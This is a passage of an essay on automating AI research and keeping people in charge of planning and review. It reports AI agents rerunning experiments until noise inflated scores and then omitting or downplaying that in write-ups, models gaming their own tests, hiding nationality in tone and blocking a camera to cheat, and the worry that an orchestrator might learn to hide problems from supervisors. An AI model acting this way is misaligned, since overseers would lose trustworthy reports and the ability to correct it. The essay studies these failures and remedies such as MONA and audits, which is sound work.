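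Agents did much worse when they had to invent a method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new post-training technique. Epoch compared their results with those of a published technique that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

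GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after allowing for its slower training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until random variation produced a better score, even though their written reasoning indicated that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted them.

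This is a serious fault in an orchestrator, because a person who relied on the write-ups would have put more computing time into methods that didn't work. Epoch's researchers therefore had to check everything. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human technique, scored higher but still couldn't match it, which suggests that coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

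*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* comes closest to testing orchestration itself. Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra money for chips. The researchers who had written the papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for a major conference. One gave it 2 out of 6, and the other 1.

Both graders said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they tested their most ambitious ideas on tiny datasets, took the failures as final, and moved on to weaker ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

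The agents also made poor use of criticism. A separate copy of the model reviewed their drafts and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to change the experiments.

Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, adds that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the opposite way when the researchers repeated one of the projects. It spent all its money in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could not use. The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software that guided the agents, but it made the same kinds of mistakes it was supposed to fix.

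There were only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. Members of the core team had also publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is not close. But the median forecast the team collected in advance gave the agents a 30 percent chance of at least a weak acceptance, so failure was likely but not certain. The pattern is also useful to know, because an AI that suggests sensible hypotheses but abandons them too early would do better with a person deciding when to give up.

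More recent models seem to have better judgement. Prime Intellect gave several of them another version of the NanoGPT speedrun without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest, although no model found a fundamentally new method. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' relevant skills are also getting harder to measure. Tests from the summer may therefore already understate what an AI orchestrator could do.

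### Easy improvements and hard ones

Why would agents beat people by a wide margin on one research problem and fail on another? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If the robot can reach a share λ of the apples, and people and agents find apples at rates h and a per dollar, then after spending H on people and A on agents the share left on the tree is

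λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

Only people reduce the second term. Suppose agents can find 40 percent of the possible improvements to an algorithm, and do so five times as fast per dollar as people.

| Amount spent | Improvements found by people alone | Improvements found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 16% |
| $440,000 | 36% | 36% |
| $1 million | 63% | 40% |
| $2 million | 86% | 40% |

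The agents' expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two are equal, here $440,000. Agents are better value than people only below this budget. Spending a second $440,000 on them would add only about four percentage points, because they would already have found most of what they can find.

In the NanoGPT speedrun up to early 2026, one person's new way of adjusting a model's weights cut training time by 21 percent, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 percent each. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents are good at improving an existing approach and worse at finding a very different one. A laboratory with such agents should let them exhaust the easy improvements, then have people look for a new direction that gives the agents more to improve.

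The model is too simple to settle who should orchestrate. It leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and treats people and agents as separate workers, although in practice they help each other. Its estimates of ability are also loose, since the note values the optimisations agents could find in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another. Each new generation of models can find more, and if λ gets close to one, little will be left that only people can find.

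### Whether a good orchestrator needs long training

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the best-known case for agents in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI answers questions and leaves the actions to people, while an agent AI acts and learns from what happens. Branwen argued that agents would win commercially because people in the loop are slow and expensive. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools, even at answering questions. Finding a good answer involves choices such as what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiment to run, and a system that learns from the results will choose better.

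Choosing the next experiment is one of Branwen's examples of such a choice, so the argument applies directly to orchestration. The argument strongly supports learning from results, but it doesn't establish how long after a choice those results must come. The Conductor learned from problems with at most five steps which models to use and when to check their work. A laboratory could similarly reward an orchestrator when a one-day experiment answers its question, without waiting for the outcome of the whole project.

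A more specific argument for training on long tasks is that it teaches judgement nobody knows how to teach directly. Someone who gives an AI a list of small theorems to prove has already decided which ones are worth proving, but an AI that spends months on a very hard theorem has to work out for itself which intermediate results will be useful. Similarly, a model trained on whole research projects might learn which surprising results are worth following up, even if its trainers could not have written down a rule for choosing them.

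This is plausible, but the training may be hard to start. If a project needs 50 good choices in a row and a model gets each right 80 percent of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so it has hardly any successes to learn from. Trainers could begin with short projects and gradually lengthen them. They could also give credit for partial success, but somebody has to recognise partial success, and training on short tasks depends on the same skill.

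Drexler's proposal and Carlsmith's analysis both support the view that short-horizon systems can be enough. Carlsmith accepts that some goals may need planning beyond human ability, but denies that this requires an AI with long-term goals of its own. He thinks much useful safety research, such as finding bugs, running short experiments and testing security, doesn't require training on long-term goals.

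For harder goals, as in his billion-dollar example, reviewers must recognise good plans that they could not have made. In the study of the two papers, the AI's own critics encouragingly found many of the right objections, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether they would have approved a good one. In Anthropic's test of next steps, the judge could see how the session had ended, a great advantage that a reviewer of a new plan doesn't have.

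The need for long-horizon training is the least supported of the four premises. No public experiment compares an orchestrator trained on project outcomes with an equally capable one trained on short tasks and then prompted to plan. This comparison could be run on a fairly small budget for problems like the NanoGPT speedrun, where a complete project can be small and a program can score the result. If the two orchestrators did equally well, the case for long-horizon training would be weaker, though the result might differ for long projects without a score.

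### What competition rewards

Companies value the time that agents save. OpenAI advertised the weeks saved on Luna, and Moonshot included its 4.5-fold reduction in waiting time in the summary of its report. Carlsmith thinks it is fair to worry that short-horizon methods might not compete with training long-horizon systems directly, and suspects that people will train long-horizon systems even where they could manage without them.

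But speed helps a laboratory compete only if its results are right. A laboratory whose orchestrator reports random variation as progress may lose more time on follow-up experiments than it saved on planning. This gives the laboratory a selfish reason to keep people in charge until the AI's judgement is good enough. The protection is incomplete, because an orchestrator could be profitable for years while its training gradually made it more likely to hide problems from its supervisors. If that led to a disaster, most of the harm might fall on people outside the company, and a rival that took the same risk would still have been faster in the meantime.

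The pressure to hand over orchestration should be strongest in research where runs take minutes or hours and a program can score the outcome. Waiting for a person adds the most delay there, and trainers can collect thousands of complete projects. The pressure should be weakest for large training runs, where a faster decision hardly changes the finishing date and each project provides very little data for training the orchestrator.

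A laboratory is therefore more likely to adopt long-horizon training gradually than to start by training an orchestrator for six-month projects. It might first train one on experiments that take an hour, then on sequences that take a day, then on projects that take a week. Each extension would look like a small change to a system that already worked. People who had approved 98 of an AI's last 100 proposals would also find it hard to justify holding up experiments over a weekend until they could approve the next one.

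## Ways to ease the bottleneck while people keep the planning

A laboratory that wants to keep people in charge can make instructions quicker to write, make results quicker to review, or keep a project moving while it waits for someone to decide. The best choice depends on how long the tasks are. In the task-length formula, with its invented six minutes to specify a task and three minutes to review each hour of work, half-hour tasks give a speedup of at most 4x. Halving the specification time raises this limit to 6.7x, while halving the review time raises it only to 4.4x. For eight-hour tasks, the limit rises from 16x to 17.8x if specification time is halved and to 26.7x if review time is halved.

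### Tests and proofs

Automatic tests reduce review time by rejecting bad attempts before a person sees them and letting the agent try again by itself. Suppose half of an agent's attempts at eight-hour tasks pass the tests, and half of those are good enough to use. Without tests, a person would specify and review four attempts for each usable result, for a speedup of 4x. With tests, the person would handle two, for a speedup of 8x. Perfect tests would reduce that to one and raise the speedup to 16x.

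The assumption that half of the passing work is unusable comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed automatic tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They would have accepted only 68 percent of a set of human changes that the projects had already merged, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After that adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge. Some were just untidy, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the original fault.

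These agents used models from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt, with no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, so the share may be lower today. But tests can't catch faults that the people writing them didn't think to check for.

Somebody also has to write the tests, so some of the work moves from reviewing code to specifying what it should do. Kwa expects agents to take on more of this work by producing evidence that their code does what the person asked. An agent might supply tests, notes on where it implemented each line of the design document or, in extreme cases, a formal proof. A program can check every step of a formal proof, so the reviewer only has to read what it proves. A proof could show that a faster training program does the same calculation as the original, but not that a recipe that works best on small models will also work best on large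 ones.

### AI reviewers and random samples

An AI reviewer can also find faults before a person starts reading. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is useful as an extra check. The result doesn't show that it could replace human reviewers, because the analysis left out bugs that people caught in time. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

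Research results may be harder for an AI to judge than code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how human experts and AI models chose experiments and interpreted the results. In the records it examined, the best human researchers first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and an AI reviewer with the same habit would approve results that were due to chance.

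People can also review a random sample. If a share f of results is faulty, a reviewer who checks n of them finds at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of results are faulty, checking 45 at random gives about a 90 percent chance of finding a fault, whether the laboratory has produced a thousand results or a million. A small sample is therefore enough to notice that agents have become careless. But someone who reads a tenth of the results will miss any particular mistake nine times out of ten, so a person should still read every result that determines what happens next.

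Sampling saves the most time on longer tasks. If people review a fifth of the work, the maximum speedup rises from 13x to 29x for four-hour tasks, but only from 4x to 4.8x for half-hour tasks, where instructions take up most of the time.

### Approving plans instead of steps

In the recipe project, a person could approve the large runs before the small ones finish. The plan might be to start the large runs if the new recipe wins by more than twice the normal variation, stop if it loses, and otherwise ask the person. One approval then covers several tasks, which reduces the time spent specifying tasks and waiting.

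Suppose a project has ten rounds of day-long experiments, and each result waits an average of 16 hours for a decision. The project then takes 400 hours. If people make three-quarters of the decisions in advance, it takes 280 hours, which is 1.4 times faster. With month-long experiments, doing the same would speed up the project by less than 2 percent.

An AI could also suggest a better plan. In the TasteVal experiments, an AI or a human researcher chose what to try on eight problems, and the same AI coder carried out the work on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best human expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because the chip ran one experiment at a time, using less computing time also shortened the wait. The experts had no AI advice, so the study doesn't show how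 well a person would do with an AI's suggestions.

All eight problems had a clear score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, an earlier model went from ahead of the experts (1.12x) to behind them (0.54x), although the experts had been able to see their scores. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. Plans are also less useful for exploratory work, where many results are surprises the plan didn't cover.

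### Starting experiments early

Speculative execution means starting work before knowing whether it will be needed. Computer processors have long done this, and *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to AI agents. While a slow step is running, a faster model guesses its result and starts whatever would come next. If the guess is wrong, the system discards the extra work. When guesses are instant and right with probability p, over many steps the method saves p/(1 + p) of the time. Even perfect guesses save only half, because the system looks just one step ahead. In tests on chess, online shopping and web searches, up to 55 percent of guesses were right, and the method saved up to 20 percent of the time.

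For AI research, the system would have to guess how an experiment will turn out. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effects of 288 changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 percent of the time about whether a change would raise or lower the score.

Suppose a project needs ten day-long tests in a row. Each test checks whether a change improves the recipe, and the next builds on whichever version won. This table shows the average results if a model predicts each winner with 82 percent accuracy.

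| What the laboratory starts each time | Days | Total runs | Wasted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next test | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The next test and its likelier follow-up | 5.7 | 11 | 1 |
| The next test and both possible follow-ups | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Every test that might be needed in the next three rounds | 4 | 22 | 12 |
| Every test that might be needed in the whole project | 1 | 1,023 | 1,013 |

Starting the likelier follow-up saves more than four days and wastes only one run. Even if the model guessed at random, the project would take 6.9 days and waste about three runs. Looking further ahead quickly increases the compute needed.

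Real projects would save less, because most results have more than two possible follow-ups. Half of the changes in the prediction study were meant to make the score worse, and outcomes may be harder to predict when every idea looks promising. If chips are scarce, each wasted run delays another project. Ye and colleagues also limit the method to actions that can be undone, so it would suit training runs, which a laboratory can stop with little loss, but not model releases.

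A person can still make every decision. If a result arrives on Friday evening, agents can run the most likely follow-up experiment over the weekend, and the person can decide on Monday whether to use it.

Predictions can also help a laboratory skip experiments. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that predicts which programs will work best before testing them. It reached a solution six times faster than agents that relied on running everything, and scored 6 percent higher. *MLE-World* (2026) uses a specially trained model that makes such predictions with little enough compute to screen many candidates, though the model is worst at predicting which programs will run out of time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide what to run first but can't yet replace the experiments.

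Predicted comments, which Tom Cunningham suggested after Kwa's game, can shorten the wait for human feedback in the same way. A draft improved with predicted comments may need fewer reviews, though each review takes just as long. If half of all drafts need a second five-day review, and predicted comments prevent half of those, drafts are ready 1.25 days sooner on average. The method fails when a reviewer has information that the agent lacks, which is often why the review is useful.

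### Training a planner on forecasts

Many of these methods would work better with an AI that was good at planning. Training it on project outcomes would bring back the dangers of long-horizon training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose an alternative called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval:

1. The AI takes an action, such as choosing the next experiment.
2. An overseer estimates how much the action will help the rest of the project, without seeing how it turns out.
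3. Training makes the action more or less likely, based on this estimate and any immediate reward.
4. The project continues, but later results never change the score for the earlier action.

The two kinds of training try to maximise different things:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's estimate of the action's future value

With MONA, an overseer who disapproved of hoarding chips could discourage it even when it later helped the project.

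In the first of three experiments with MONA, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its reward was high but its code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA the reward was lower and the code was better. The follow-up post *MONA Three Month Later* says this task is meant to represent work such as research, where people may rely on an AI to help define success.

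In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers used synthetic data in which nationality predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.

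The third was a simple grid world in which an agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 percent of the time. An agent trained with MONA never cheated, and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

The overseer's estimate must not depend on the actual outcome. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as the approval score. The model in training once again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality. *MONA Three Month Later* warns that a very accurate forecast, such as one from a prediction market, could cause the same problem. A laboratory could therefore use AI predictions to schedule experiments, but should be wary of using them to train its planner.

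A laboratory could probably use MONA to train an orchestrator without long-horizon training, though nobody has tried this on a research project. Every decision gets its own score, which avoids the credit assignment problem. Sakana AI's small orchestrator learned from at least 51,200 plans. If a person spent five minutes scoring each one, the scoring would take about 4,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. A large laboratory could easily pay for that.

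The closest evidence comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which trained a model to write research plans without carrying them out. During training, a model graded the plans against criteria taken from scientific papers. Machine-learning experts judged that the training had significantly improved the plans, but their judgment doesn't show that the planned research would have succeeded.

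MONA's main weakness is that it can teach only strategies that the overseer recognises as good. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult for MONA to produce anything like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which at first looked like a mistake to top Go players. But the researchers expect overseers to find judging a plan easier than making one, so the AI could still become the better planner. The AI could also learn to make a bad action look good, because MONA only prevents cheating that takes several steps. The researchers therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can accurately evaluate.

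Replacing the human overseer with a trained model would be cheaper but less reliable. When Heath tried this in the grid world, the best agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. That may be because its training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment.

### Making sure that people understand what they approve

Faster review can become a formality. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found signs of this in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024, but by June 2026 they wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines of code. For changes with signs of AI use, the comment rate was 36 percent of the early-2024 level. Fewer comments could also mean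 that the code has improved or that AI reviewers now catch routine problems, so this is only weak evidence that people understand the code less.

Bodkin and colleagues propose directly testing whether a team understands its work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and study it in advance. They would question the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes, at short notice and without letting them use AI to answer. Someone on the team would have to be able to explain each important part, but not why the neural network behaves as it does. If the team failed, the laboratory would have to pause the work and any release that depended on it until the team fixed the problem.

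Auditors could check a small random sample of projects. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory staff's time, not counting setup. In a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, 150 hours is about 0.03 percent of their working time over three months.

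The larger drawback is the time people need to understand the work well enough to pass an audit. If this doubled review from three minutes to six for each hour of work, the maximum speedup for eight-hour tasks would fall from 16x to 8.9x. I think a laboratory that relies on human oversight for safety should accept this slowdown, since otherwise part of its speedup comes from not checking the work properly. No laboratory has tried these audits, though, so we don't know whether different auditors would reach the same verdict, or whether people who pass would be better at noticing mistakes.

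### How much speed a laboratory could win back

Spending less human time on planning and review would help every laboratory, including those that give their agents long tasks. This table applies the task-length formula to agents that succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person 64 hours.

| Change | Speedup with four-hour tasks | Speedup with the best task length | Share of the best speedup that four-hour tasks achieve |
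|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8x | 15.1x | 85% |
| Specification takes half as long | 15.3x | 16.3x | 94% |
| Review takes half as long | 19.2x | 26.9x | 71% |
| Both take half as long | 25.5x | 30.1x | 85% |

If a laboratory uses four-hour tasks, halving its review time speeds it up more than switching to longer tasks would have done at the old review time. But if its competitors also halve their review time, it falls further behind them, because quicker review increases the advantage of long tasks. Quicker specification reduces that advantage, so a laboratory that wants to keep its tasks short has more reason to invest in reusable instructions and approved plans.

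In the earlier example, short tasks cut labour uplift from 10x to 5x. Doubling the work each person can direct would restore it to 10x, but that would not match a competitor whose AI orchestrator gave it an uplift of 100x.

Plan approval, automatic tests and speculative execution work best when experiments are short and easy to score, which is also when the pressure to adopt an AI orchestrator is strongest.
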